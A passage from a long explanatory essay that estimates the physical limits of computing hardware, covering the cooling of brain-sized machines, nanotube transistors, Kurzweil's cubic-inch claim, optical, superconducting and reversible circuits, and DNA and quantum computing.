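2. The heat through each square centimetre therefore doubles.
3. The heat has half as far to travel, so the same temperature difference produces twice the gradient and drives twice the flow.

The smaller brain would therefore be no hotter than the original. The critic was least sure of the third step. Without it, halving the width would at worst double the temperature difference between the brain and its surroundings. Even then, engineers could use a colder coolant. Brain tissue is at most about 2.5 °C warmer than the blood, and liquid nitrogen would allow a difference almost 100 times as large.

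Cannell replied that the brain already has liquid cooling, so the proposal amounts to shrinking the brain and cooling it harder. Each litre of coolant can absorb only so much heat, and he argued that how much coolant can flow through a body depends on its surface area. Halving the radius would then cut the heat removed to a quarter but the heat produced only to a half. He added that active cooling uses energy and that colder surroundings on Earth would hardly bring gains of several orders of magnitude.

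Cannell's rule about coolant is reasonable, but a rough calculation using it supports his critic. If water flowed at one metre per second through a cube of the brain's volume, in channels taking up a quarter of its cross-section, about three litres would pass through every second. If the water warmed by 50 °C, it would remove about 600 kilowatts. A cube a tenth as wide would have a hundredth of the cross-section and could still lose 6 kilowatts, hundreds of times the heat the brain produces. Narrow channels need more pressure, and living tissue could not tolerate such a rise in temperature, but a machine would not have to be as large as a brain for either reason.

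In the same estimate, heat becomes a serious obstacle by 1 GHz. Cannell calculates that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at a clock rate of 1 kHz would use 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz and 10 megawatts at 1 GHz. Water could easily cool the brain-sized cube at 1 MHz, but at 1 GHz the cube would produce about 16 times as much heat as the water could remove.

### How a nanotube transistor works

Kurzweil's favourite material for three-dimensional computers was the carbon nanotube, a sheet of carbon one atom thick rolled into a tube 1 to 2 nanometres wide. He wrote that its atoms form pentagons, but in the tube's walls they form hexagons.

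In a nanotube transistor, one or more tubes bridge two metal contacts, called the source and the drain. A third electrode, the gate, lies across the middle of the tubes, separated from them by a thin insulator. The voltage on the gate raises or lowers an energy barrier inside the tubes, which blocks the current or lets it through. Electrons rarely scatter as they move along a nanotube, so it can carry a large current at a low voltage. This saves energy, because the energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage.

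A transistor's manufacturing temperature may matter more for stacking than its speed. Manufacturers can make carbon nanotubes separately, then deposit them from a liquid onto a finished chip near room temperature without damaging the circuits underneath.

Nanotubes have proved hard to use in large numbers. The angle at which the carbon sheet rolls up determines how the tube conducts, and in an ordinary batch about a third of the tubes behave like metals. A metallic tube conducts regardless of the gate voltage, so a transistor that contains one may never switch off. Chemists can remove nearly all of the metallic tubes, but even at a purity of 99.9999%, a chip with 10^11 transistors and five tubes in each would contain 500,000 of them.

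The tubes must also lie parallel and close together, because a single tube carries too little current for fast circuits. In 2020 a group at Peking University reported 100 to 200 aligned tubes per micrometre across a 10-centimetre wafer, with a purity above 99.9999%.

The metal contacts also limit nanotube transistors. Even a perfect contact leaves a resistance of about 6,500 ohms per tube, and the resistance usually rises as the contact gets shorter. Small transistors need short contacts, so they lose part of the nanotube's advantage. In 2015, IBM researchers joined the metal to the ends of the tube instead of laying it along the sides, which kept the resistance from rising in contacts shorter than 10 nanometres. They showed this in individual transistors, but a computer needs billions that all behave alike.

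### Computers built from nanotubes

The machines built so far show how far the technology still has to go.

| Year | Builders | Nanotube transistors | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Stanford | 178 | Counted and sorted numbers, one bit at a time |
| 2017 | Stanford and MIT | More than 2 million | Sensed and identified gases |
| 2019 | MIT | More than 14,000 | Ran standard programs on 16-bit data |
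| 2024 | Peking University | 3,000 | Recognised handwritten digits |

The Stanford computer of 2013 ran at 1 kHz and had a single instruction, which was enough in principle to carry out any computation. The 2017 chip had many more transistors because most were copies of the same simple sensor. It also had layers of memory and silicon logic, connected by dense vertical wiring.

RV16X-NANO, a processor MIT built in 2019, is the most complete computer of the four, though Rubin has more than twenty million times as many transistors. Its designers found that metallic tubes harm some combinations of logic gates much more than others. By avoiding the vulnerable combinations, they lowered the required purity from 99.999999% to about 99.99%, which suppliers could already provide.

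Peking University's chip is a tensor processor, which does the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Its nine processing units multiply 2-bit numbers and together use 295 microwatts. It ran a small image-recognition network that classified 88% of the test digits correctly. The group projected that an 8-bit version with 180-nanometre features, a size that silicon factories reached around 2000, would run at 850 MHz and perform 10^12 operations per joule. Rubin performs about twice as many per joule at 16 bits. The projected efficiency is impressive for such coarse features, but it does not suggest an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

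In December 2025 a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT presented a layered chip made in a commercial factory owned by the American company SkyWater. The chip stacks silicon transistors, nanotube transistors and a memory that stores data as changes in electrical resistance. In early tests it performed about four times as well as a comparable flat chip, and in simulations taller versions performed up to twelve times as well on AI tasks. The improvement comes mostly from short, plentiful connections between memory and logic. Nanotubes contribute because manufacturers can add them without overheating the layers below, so their first commercial use in computing may be as a supplement to silicon.

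Earlier hopes for quick success with nanotubes were not met, which is a reason for caution. In 2003 the company Nantero put ten billion nanotube junctions on a single wafer, for a memory that seemed able to replace DRAM, flash and disks. More than twenty years later, data centres still store data on disks and silicon flash.

### Kurzweil's cubic inch

Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as a human brain. He estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, so the circuitry would perform 2 × 10^22 per second in 16 cubic centimetres.

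A cubic inch has enough room for that much arithmetic. At Rubin's clock rate, it would need about 8 × 10^12 multiplying units working at once, and each could occupy a cube a little over a micrometre wide. Current factories can fit a simple 4-bit multiplier into about a square micrometre of a single layer. Memory would be a tighter fit, because storing a million brains with 10^14 one-byte synapses each would leave about 20 cubic nanometres per bit, a cube less than three nanometres wide. No existing memory is nearly that dense, but known physics does not rule it out.

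The power depends on the energy of one operation:

| Energy per operation | Joules | Power of the cubic inch |
|---|---|---|
| One erased bit at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^-21 | 60 watts |
| 500 erased bits, as in a digital 8-bit multiplication | 1.5 × 10^-18 | 30 kilowatts |
| Best possible conventional chip, 4-bit, as estimated by Ho and colleagues | 2 × 10^-16 | 4 megawatts |
| One femtojoule | 10^-15 | 20 megawatts |
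| Rubin at its 4-bit peak | 5 × 10^-14 | 1 gigawatt |

An ordinary fan could cool a cubic inch that used 60 watts. At a femtojoule per operation, each square centimetre of its surface would have to give off about 500 kilowatts of heat, 80 times as much as the same area of the Sun's surface. At Rubin's efficiency, the cubic inch would need the output of a large nuclear reactor to run.

Internal cooling would allow a remarkable amount of computation in a cubic inch, but still far less than a million brains' worth. With the same assumptions as for the brain-sized cube, water could remove about 34 kilowatts from a cubic inch. At a femtojoule per operation, that would be enough to run 1,700 of Kurzweil's brains. The number would rise to about 8,000 at the efficiency of the best conventional chip and fall to 34 at Rubin's efficiency.

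Kurzweil's claim therefore depends on the assumption, unstated in 2001, that an operation would use no more than a few hundred times the Landauer limit. The transistors' size and speed, which he emphasized, matter much less, because faster or denser circuits only produce more heat in the same space if each operation uses as much energy as before. Nanotubes can lower the voltage and shorten the wires, but nothing shown so far brings them close to that energy. A lower estimate of the brain's computation would help his claim more. With Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a million brains would use 1 megawatt at a femtojoule per operation, about 30 times what the water could remove, and the best conventional chip would exceed the limit only sixfold.

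Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil raised his estimate for the cubic inch to the equivalent of about a hundred million brains. He had also halved his estimate for the brain to 10^16 calculations per second, so the total rose 50-fold, to 10^24. That rate would take 3 kilowatts if each operation erased one bit at the Landauer limit, and a gigawatt if each used a femtojoule. Water could carry off the heat only if each operation used no more than about 11 times the Landauer limit. *Who rules, information technology* (2014), a summary of his views, repeats the figure as "up to 100 million times".

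By 2005 Kurzweil had recognised that heat would be a problem. He noted that many slow processors run cooler than a few fast ones, but did not think parallelism would be enough. He was counting on reversible computing, which does not erase bits and so avoids both the 60-watt minimum and the megawatts.

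## Optical, superconducting and reversible circuits

A conventional chip uses energy to charge its wires and then discards the charge. Light carries signals without charging a wire, superconductors carry current without resistance, and reversible circuits recover most of the charge. Cannell left all three out of his efficiency limit, so machines built on them could in principle exceed it. They would not necessarily be faster, because some of these circuits save energy only by running slowly.

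### How light multiplies a vector by a matrix

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying a vector, which is a list of N numbers, by a matrix, a table of N × N weights. Each output is the sum of all N inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, so the whole product takes N^2 multiply-and-add steps. An array of modulators, devices that dim a beam by a chosen amount, can do this with brightness:

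1. The machine sets the brightness of N beams to the N inputs.
2. Lenses or branching guides split each beam into N copies, and each copy passes through a modulator that lets through a fraction equal to one weight.
3. For each output, a detector collects N of the dimmed beams and produces a current proportional to their total.

Brightness cannot be negative, so an optical machine that represents numbers as brightness has to handle positive and negative numbers separately. One multiplication becomes four when inputs and weights can both have either sign (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*).

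A mesh of interferometers avoids this by making light waves interfere. Each interferometer splits light between two paths, delays the light in one path slightly and recombines the two. The delay determines whether the waves reinforce or cancel at each of two exits, and so how the light divides between them. A grid of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can perform any transformation of N beams that conserves their total energy. Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues explain in *Metadevices that compute* (2026) that any matrix is the product of two such transformations with a separate scaling of each channel in between. Two meshes joined by a row of attenuators can therefore multiply by any matrix, apart from an overall scale factor.

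In both designs the multiplication uses almost no energy, because the light only passes through. The machine uses its energy to create N inputs and read N outputs. If each conversion takes energy e, the energy per multiply-and-add step is 2N × e/N^2, or 2e/N. At one picojoule per conversion, this comes to 31 femtojoules for a 64 × 64 matrix and 2 femtojoules for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. A digital chip has to switch transistors for every step, so the energy its arithmetic uses per step doesn't fall as the matrix grows.

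An optical processor saves time mainly by completing all N^2 steps in one pass, rather than by moving signals faster. According to Zhu and colleagues, light in a chip's waveguides travels at 30% to 50% of its speed in empty space, about as fast as a signal in a good electrical line.

### Where the advantage runs out

The saving depends on conversions using little energy, but their energy use rises with precision. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, a converter's power doubles with each additional bit, so an 8-bit converter uses 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. The laser's power also doubles with each bit, because the detector has to distinguish finer levels of light. In their simulations, conversion and modulation took more energy than the laser or the movement of data.

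Larger matrices also lose more light. If light lost 2% of its energy in each interferometer, 27% would survive a row of 64, but only about two billionths would survive a row of 1,000. *All-optical temporal integration mediated by subwavelength heat antennas* gives such losses and the size of the components as the reasons matrices larger than 64 × 64 have been difficult to build.

The weights also have to stay fixed long enough to justify the effort of setting them. In attention, however, a language model multiplies numbers computed from the tokens by each other, so both factors change with the text. Zhu and colleagues report that calculating the settings for a 12 × 12 mesh takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, more than ten million times as long as light takes to cross the chip. Fast modulators avoid this delay, and in simulation an 8-bit design that uses them for both factors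 was more energy-efficient than NVIDIA's B200, a chip from the generation before Rubin.

A neural network also needs a nonlinear step between its matrix multiplications, such as setting negative results to zero. Without it, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Beams of light pass through one another almost undisturbed, so most designers use electronics for this step, which requires another conversion between light and electrical signals. MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a chip that performs the nonlinear step on the chip itself.

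The size of optical components is the hardest limit to remove, because a waveguide can't confine light to a width much below its wavelength. Interferometers are commonly tens to hundreds of micrometres long, around a thousand times the 48-nanometre spacing of transistor gates. Beams of different colours can share a waveguide, which partly makes up for the low density of components.

### The machines of 2025 and 2026

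In 2025 *Nature* published accounts of three optical computers. The American company Lightmatter built the first and describes it in *A New Kind of Computer*. Its competitor Lightelligence built the second, PACE, and Lightelligence researchers discuss both PACE and Lightmatter's machine in a review, *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026). *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, describes the third, a Microsoft machine that combines light with analog electronics.

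| Machine | Tasks | Precision | Time per pass | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, four 128 × 128 arrays | Classifying images and text, playing Atari games | 16-bit numbers in blocks that share a scale | 1 to 2 ns between passes, calculated from the total rate | 8 × 10^11 |
| PACE, one 64 × 64 array | Optimization | 7.6 bits on average | 3 ns | 2.4 × 10^12 |
| Microsoft, one 16 × 16 array | Classifying small images, fitting curves, optimization | 9-bit weights | 20 ns | 5 × 10^14, projected for a larger machine |

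Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 8.2 × 10^11 operations per joule. Hadia and colleagues put NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, at 7.8 × 10^11 16-bit operations per joule, a little over half the H100's figure, so the optical processor is only about as efficient as the older chip. They warn that published efficiencies differ in what they count as an operation and which components' power they include. In heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, the physicist Mario Chemnitz calculates a tenfold advantage over the A100, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. He also says Lightmatter doesn't disclose enough for a conclusive assessment.

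The processor's accuracy varies with the task. Liu and colleagues report that, without retraining, it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on a standard set of small photographs. On questions in ordinary language, it reached just under 30% of a conventional processor's accuracy, according to heise online. Still, the machine ran existing networks unmodified, and Lightmatter believes it was the first optical processor to do so accurately.

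PACE is the best evidence for serial speed. It solves Ising problems, in which each of many variables must be +1 or −1 and every pair adds a penalty or a reward depending on whether the two agree. The machine multiplies its current guess by a matrix, uses the result to form a new guess and repeats, adding noise to keep it from getting stuck on poor solutions. Each pass needs the result of the one before, so the delay per pass matters more than total throughput. Liu and colleagues report that PACE finds solutions about a hundred times sooner than commercial GPUs. Each pass takes 3 nanoseconds, only about seven ticks of Rubin's clock. PACE's energy efficiency, including the lasers, is unremarkable.

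Microsoft's computer also works in a loop. Sixteen tiny lamps shine through a screen whose pixels hold the weights, and detectors pass the sums to analog circuits that apply the nonlinear step and drive the lamps again. The signal stays analog until the end, so the machine needs no digital conversion on each pass. It classified small images using 256 weights, or 4,096 when it ran 16 small networks in turn. It also found the best way to settle a batch of 46 simulated financial transactions. Image classification takes about nine passes, or 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers then sample the result for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise. Light travels six metres in the 20 nanoseconds each pass takes, so the electronics account for nearly all of that time.

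Kalinin and colleagues estimate that a future machine with 25 modules and 100 million weights, running at 2 GHz on 800 watts, would perform 5 × 10^14 operations per joule, compared with 4.5 × 10^12 for the best GPUs at the same 8-bit precision. The projected efficiency is ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, but below the upper limit for conventional chips, which is about 1.2 × 10^15 at 8 bits based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

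Even that machine would be far less compact than a brain. Each module would hold 4 million weights and measure about 4 centimetres. Storing 10^14 weights would take 25 million modules, or 50 million with separate modules for positive and negative weights. If each module were a cube, the 50 million would fill 3,200 cubic metres. Light takes about 50 nanoseconds to cross a cube of that volume, or 100 ticks at 2 GHz.

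The 2026 results include careful engineering but no comparable increase in scale. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical processor installed in a standard server rack and connected to ordinary AI software, but it has only nine inputs and three outputs. *LightIN*, a programmable 4 × 4 chip, uses 1.9 picojoules per multiply-and-add step at a little over 6 bits, while Rubin uses about 1 picojoule at 16 bits and about 0.1 at 4 bits. *Monolithic Silicon‐Photonics Sign‐Sign Dot‐Product Circuits* (Chaudhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured 2.2 picojoules per bit for each step and a target of tens of femtojoules.

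Some reported efficiencies are thousands of times higher. AAAS's *Introducing LightGen, a chip for ultra-fast, ultra-efficient generative AI* (2025) claims gains of several orders of magnitude for an all-optical chip that generates images. An earlier vision chip, ACCEL, reached 7.5 × 10^16 operations per joule when sorting images into three classes. Hadia and colleagues note that more than 99% of those operations are the digital equivalent of light spreading through the chip's optics. By the same count, an ordinary camera lens performs an enormous computation without drawing any power. The figure is fair for that one task, but it can't be used to predict how efficiently the chip would run a different network.

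### Light between chips

Light has a clearer advantage in moving data than in computing with it. An optical link uses its energy at the two ends, so the energy per bit hardly depends on distance. If the ends together use 5 picojoules per bit, the link uses less energy than a chip wire at 100 femtojoules per millimetre once the distance exceeds 5 centimetres. Better electrical lines increase that threshold. Light is therefore better suited to connections between packages and racks than to the shortest connections, where metal uses less energy.

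Lightmatter's own products have followed this logic. The foreword to its account of the processor says that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the company's recent products as overwhelmingly for interconnect. One of them, the Passage M1000, is a slab of optical wiring that other chips sit on. It carries a total of 114 terabits (14 terabytes) per second, about three quarters of the bandwidth between one Rubin GPU and its memory. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that the company showed four racks of production hardware in 2025.

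Optical links mainly increase throughput and save energy. They don't reduce the signal's travel time, which is about 100 nanoseconds over 20 metres of glass fibre. They can still help a model finish a single text sooner, because they let engineers spread the model over more chips while keeping each chip supplied with data.

### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits offer the largest gain in clock rate. Their switch is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a barrier about a nanometre thick. Current crosses the barrier without voltage until it exceeds a critical value, often around 100 microamperes. The junction then emits a voltage pulse lasting a few picoseconds and returns to its resting state. Quantum mechanics fixes the pulse's voltage multiplied by its duration at 2.07 × 10^-15 volt-seconds, called the flux quantum. In the best-known form of superconducting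 logic, which physicists in Moscow proposed in 1985, a pulse between two clock ticks means 1 and its absence means 0.

A simple superconducting circuit that passes on every second pulse reached 770 GHz in the 1990s. Larger circuits run at about 20 to 50 GHz, up to 20 times Rubin's clock rate. Each switching event uses roughly the critical current times the flux quantum, or 2 × 10^-19 joules, which is within the range Ho and colleagues allow for the best possible transistor. However, superconducting wires add almost no loss, whereas the wires of a good conventional chip use as much energy as its switches.

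Refrigeration cancels most of this advantage. The usual material, niobium, has to operate at about 4 kelvin. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 70 watts to move one watt of heat from that temperature to a warm room. Large real ones need several hundred watts, and small ones need more. If the refrigerator needs 400 watts, each switching event uses 8 × 10^-17 joules, including cooling. A 4-bit operation that takes 300 events, the middle of the range Ho and colleagues use, then needs 2.4 × 10^-14 joules, about half as much as on Rubin. The original circuits use more energy because they also lose some in the resistors that supply their current.

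Memory is a greater obstacle. Superconducting logic stores a bit as a current circulating in a loop. To hold one flux quantum at 100 microamperes, the loop needs an inductance of about 20 picohenries, which takes tens of micrometres of ordinary superconducting wire. Engineers therefore fit only around a million bits into a square centimetre. At that density, storing the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 bytes would take at least 80,000 square metres. A superconducting processor could fetch data from warm memory instead, but a round trip through a metre of cable takes about 10 nanoseconds, or 500 clock cycles at 50 GHz.

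The gain in serial speed therefore holds for calculations that fit in a very small memory but mostly disappears for a large neural network. Even on the chip, a signal moving at 10^8 metres per second travels only 2 millimetres in one clock tick.

Slower superconducting circuits can use much less energy. In 2020 engineers at Yokohama National University reported a four-bit processor with about 20,000 junctions, each of which uses about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules to switch at 5 GHz. With the same allowance for refrigeration and the same 300 events, an operation would need 1.7 × 10^-16 joules, about as much as in the best possible conventional chip. The circuits save energy by changing their supply current gradually instead of abruptly, a principle also used in reversible silicon.

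### Why slow charging saves energy

A wire in a chip acts as a capacitor, and charging it suddenly is wasteful however good the wire is.

1. To bring a capacitance C to voltage V, a fixed supply delivers a charge of C × V at voltage V, which takes an energy of CV^2.
2. The capacitor stores half of this energy. The other half turns into heat in the circuit's resistance, R.
3. When the circuit later connects the wire to ground, the stored half turns into heat as well.

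In an adiabatic circuit, the supply raises its voltage steadily over a time t much longer than R × C. The current is CV/t, and the heat is the current squared times R times t, or CV^2 × RC/t. Ramping the voltage back down loses the same amount and returns the rest of the energy to the supply. The loss over a whole cycle is 2RC/t times the loss from sudden charging and discharging. A ramp 100 times as long as RC therefore loses 2% as much, and doubling the ramp time halves the loss.

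Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock rate cuts the energy to a quarter. This is correct for power, but the energy per operation only halves. Power falls to a quarter because the circuit also performs half as many operations per second.

Two conditions make this difficult in practice. The power supply has to take the energy back and reuse it, usually by swapping it between the chip's capacitance and a coil, as a pendulum swaps energy between height and speed. The circuit must also keep track of which wires are charged, because a transistor that switches on with a voltage across it lets the charge rush through and lose its energy at once. A circuit loses that information when it overwrites its inputs. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014), in *Adiabatic CMOS*, propose charging the stages of a calculation in order, holding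 every intermediate result, and then discharging them in reverse order. Energy recovery thus requires the same reversible steps that let a computer avoid Landauer's limit on erasing bits, along with more transistors and a more complicated design.

Slowing a circuit down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak current even when they are off, and the energy lost this way grows with the time each operation takes. If t is that time, the total loss has the form a/t + b × t, which is smallest when t is the square root of a/b.

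### Vaire's test chip

In May, Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's claim that its first components could halve the electricity used by many computations. Nobody outside the company had yet verified the claim. The company's test chip, Ice River, worked in August. Earley told eeNews Europe that her team had put most of its effort into the resonator that recycles the energy and had limited the logic to adders and circuits that pass bits along a row. A second chip would focus on logic, with the goal of competitive power, performance and area.

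Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors for the Ice River chip of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, where 1 is break-even. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy Ice River used, the savings are 44% and 29%. TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* gives a reduction of about 30%, which is consistent with the adder's figure. The chip handles data at 500 MHz, a fifth of Rubin's clock rate, and Vaire is aiming for 1 GHz in production.

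A saving of 29% is small beside the roughly twofold improvement that a new generation of ordinary chips can bring, but it matters because it accounts for the energy used by the power supply. Michael Frank, who has since moved from Sandia to Vaire, says in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board resonant power supply, and that neither saves a meaningful amount of energy alone. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, considers Ice River much closer to a useful reversible chip than anything before it.

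### Many slow circuits instead of a few fast ones

A machine with M adiabatic circuits, each performing f operations per second, has a throughput of M × f. The energy per operation is proportional to f, so the power is proportional to M × f^2. With 100 times as many circuits, each at a tenth of the speed, the machine performs ten times as many operations per second on the same power. A conventional machine would need about ten times the power for the same increase, because its energy per operation stays about the same.

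Adiabatic operation makes it more useful to build circuits in three dimensions. If engineers stack n adiabatic layers and slow each by the square root of n, the stack gives off no more heat than a single layer running at full speed, and its throughput rises by the square root of n. The brain is built similarly, with many slow elements packed into a volume, although its neurons don't recover their signal energy.

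At the efficiency of the best possible conventional chip, Kurzweil's cubic inch, equivalent by his estimate to a million brains, would use 4 megawatts, about 120 times as much as water could remove. If adiabatic circuits lost that much energy per operation at Rubin's clock rate, and leakage were negligible, they would have to run 120 times slower, at 20 MHz, for water to cool them. To keep the same throughput, the cubic inch would need 120 times as many multipliers, about 10^15. Each would have to fit into a cube a quarter of a micrometre wide, in a stack of 100,000 layers, with no room left for memory. The machine would have the throughput Kurzweil promised, but a chain of dependent steps that took one second at Rubin's clock rate would take two minutes.

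## DNA computing and quantum computing

Reversible circuits save energy by running slowly and in large numbers. DNA computing takes this approach much further, because a drop of water holds trillions of strands, each reaction uses very little energy, and an answer can take hours. Quantum computers are also slow, but they can solve certain problems in far fewer steps. Kurzweil listed both among the successors to silicon.

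### Adleman's experiment

In 1994 Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used DNA to find a route through a map. A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T. A pairs with T, and C pairs with G, so two strands stick together when their sequences are complementary.

The map had seven cities connected by 14 one-way roads, and the task was to get from a given start to a given finish while visiting every city exactly once. Anyone could solve a map this small by looking at it, but for large maps nobody knows a method that is always fast. Adleman proceeded as follows:

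1. He gave each city a random sequence of 20 bases. For each road, he ordered a strand made of the last 10 bases of the city it left and the first 10 of the city it entered. Roads from the start or into the finish included that city's whole sequence.
2. He mixed about 3 × 10^13 copies of each road with strands complementary to the cities. A complementary strand acts as a splint that holds the end of one road against the beginning of the next, and an enzyme then joins them. Random routes through the map formed in enormous numbers.
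3. He used the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA between two chosen sequences, to multiply only the routes with the right start and finish.
4. He sorted the molecules by length in a gel and kept those of 140 bases, which is seven cities of 20 bases each.
5. He attached strands complementary to one city to magnetic beads and kept the molecules that stuck to them. He repeated this for each of the five cities between the start and the finish. A molecule that is seven cities long and contains all seven must visit each of them once.
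6. He multiplied the remaining molecules and measured how far along the strand each city lay. The distances of 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 bases gave the order of the route.

The work took about seven days, including a full day for the magnetic separation.

Adleman's estimates of what the method could do attracted as much attention as the experiment. Counting each joining of two strands as one operation, he estimated that the second step had performed about 10^14 operations, and he thought 10^20 was feasible. One joule of chemical energy is enough for 2 × 10^19 joinings, and Landauer's principle allows at most 17 times as many operations per joule at room temperature. The supercomputers of the time performed at most 10^9 operations per joule, and a Rubin GPU performs 2 × 10^13 with 4-bit numbers.

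Joining two strands is much simpler than multiplying two numbers, but even if a multiplication took 500 joinings, DNA would perform 4 × 10^16 multiplications per joule, 2,000 times as many as Rubin. However, this estimate excludes the energy used by the laboratory equipment. If the equipment used just one kilowatt-hour during the week, the experiment performed about 3 × 10^7 operations per joule, almost a million times fewer than Rubin. Adleman's larger version, with 10^20 operations, would roughly match Rubin if it used no more electricity than the small one.

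### The weight of all possible routes

In 1995 Juris Hartmanis, a founder of computational complexity theory, pointed out that the method needs at least one molecule for every route it tests. He calculated that for a map of about 200 cities, the DNA would weigh more than the Earth.

The weight of DNA needed grows quickly with the number of cities. If two roads leave every city, a map of n cities has about 2^n routes. At 20 bases per city, one copy of every route would weigh a little under a kilogram for 70 cities, 1.4 million tonnes for 100, and more than the Earth for a little over 150. The exact threshold depends on the number of roads and the length of the strands, but denser coding would add only a few cities.

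Adleman had recognised that the amount of DNA would grow exponentially, although the number of laboratory steps would grow only in proportion to the number of cities. This kind of parallelism doesn't reduce the total work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that whatever 10^20 processors can do in a given time, one processor can do in 10^20 times as long. Conventional programs do better on large maps because they rule out most routes without testing them. *Nano scale instance-based learning using non-specific hybridization of DNA sequences* says that the exponential amounts of DNA frustrated this research, and that the field turned to circuits made of reacting strands.

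### DNA networks that classify patterns

In these circuits, a short strand is paired with part of a longer one, leaving a few of the longer strand's bases exposed. A third strand that matches the longer one better can attach to those bases and push the short strand off. The released strand can then do the same to another pair, so one reaction provides the input to the next. The designer chooses the sequences so that each strand reacts only with its intended partners, and sets the weights of a neural network through the strands' concentrations.

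Lulu Qian, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck built a network of four artificial neurons this way, which they describe in *Neural network computation with DNA strand displacement cascades* (2011). It stored the answers of four scientists to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the scientist was British. A player thought of one of the scientists and added strands for some of the answers. The color of the fluorescence then identified the scientist or showed that the clues were insufficient or contradictory. Each question could be answered yes, answered no or left unanswered, which allows 81 combinations. The researchers tested 27 and got the right result every time. According to Caltech, where they worked, the network used 112 different strands and took eight hours per answer. Each test tube worked only once because the process used up its molecules.

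By 2018 Kevin Cherry and Qian had built a network that recognised handwritten digits on a 10 × 10 pixel grid, with 20 strands representing the dark pixels of each image. It correctly classified 36 sixes and sevens, according to The Register's *Boffins build neural networks fashioned out of DNA molecules* (2018), but each run still took hours. *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* reports that other researchers have since built a network that sorts 144-bit patterns into 32 categories.

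In all three cases the designers calculated the weights on an ordinary computer. In *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks*, Cherry and Qian (2025) did the learning in the test tube. They added example images along with strands that gave the correct label. Each example activated molecules that link the image's pixels to its label, so the concentrations of activated molecules gradually recorded what the examples of each digit had in common. The same mixture could learn different sets of 100-bit patterns, depending on the examples it received.

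The 2025 network took seven years to develop, including three on a first design that Cherry and Qian abandoned. *A profile in courage*, a forum post about the work, reports that the network uses about 1,200 different strands and is 53% to 81% accurate, depending on the digit. Caltech's *DNA-based neural network learns from examples to solve problems* gives an example in which the network chooses between 0 and 1, where guessing would be right half the time. The network can't be reset, so engineers can't train it through repeated small corrections, as they do electronic networks. *DNA Circuits That Learn* (Huang and Noh, 2025) adds that longer patterns and more categories cause more unintended reactions.

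A different design, published in *Nature* in September 2026, removes one of these limits. Researchers at Maynooth University in Ireland mix short strands with a long scaffold strand, then heat and cool the mixture. The short strands compete for places on the scaffold, and the researchers choose the sequences so that the most stable arrangement encodes the answer. The machine added 10 and 3 in 30 seconds, but sums with numbers in the tens of millions took up to 14 hours. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Build a World-First DNA Computer That Runs Without Continuous Power* reports that it could perform up to 25 calculations in a row. Abeer Eshra, one of the researchers, told Live Science's *Scientists build a DNA computer that can perform calculations* that such machines are not meant to replace electronic ones.

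### Speed and energy in a test tube

DNA computers are slower than nerve cells. Thirty seconds is about 70 billion ticks of Rubin's clock, and by Kurzweil's figures a single synapse could perform 6,000 calculations in that time. Diffusion is the main reason DNA computers are slow. At a synapse, transmitter molecules drift across a gap of about 20 nanometres, whereas strands in a test tube drift through the liquid until they happen to meet the right partner. Higher concentrations bring partners together sooner but cause more unintended reactions.

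DNA compares better on energy, but only for single reactions. A droplet of Cherry and Qian's network holds billions of strands of more than a thousand types, roughly a million or more copies of each, and all the copies do the same calculation. If each copy used as much energy as one molecule of ATP releases, about 10^-19 joules, a million copies would use 10^-13 joules for each step of the network. That is twice what Rubin uses for a 4-bit operation. DNA's efficiency would help only if different molecules did different useful work, as in Adleman's search, and nobody has found a way to run a large neural network like that.

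DNA's clearest advantage is storage density. Adleman put it at about one bit per cubic nanometre, so the 10^14 to 10^15 bytes of a human brain would fit into less than a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. Kurzweil's cubic inch allows about 20 cubic nanometres for each bit, which is more than DNA would need at Adleman's density. But a computer has to read its working memory many times per second, and reading DNA takes laboratory work.

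### Superposition and interference

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A qubit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, which means it has a number, called an amplitude, for each of the two values. A set of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2^n possible n-bit strings. Measuring the qubits produces one of these strings, and the probability of each string is the square of the size of its amplitude.

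A quantum computer can apply a test to a superposition of N candidate answers in one step, but measuring the result then gives one candidate at random, with a 1/N chance of being the right one, the same as a guess. Many popular articles are therefore misleading when they conclude that a quantum computer tries all possible answers at once.

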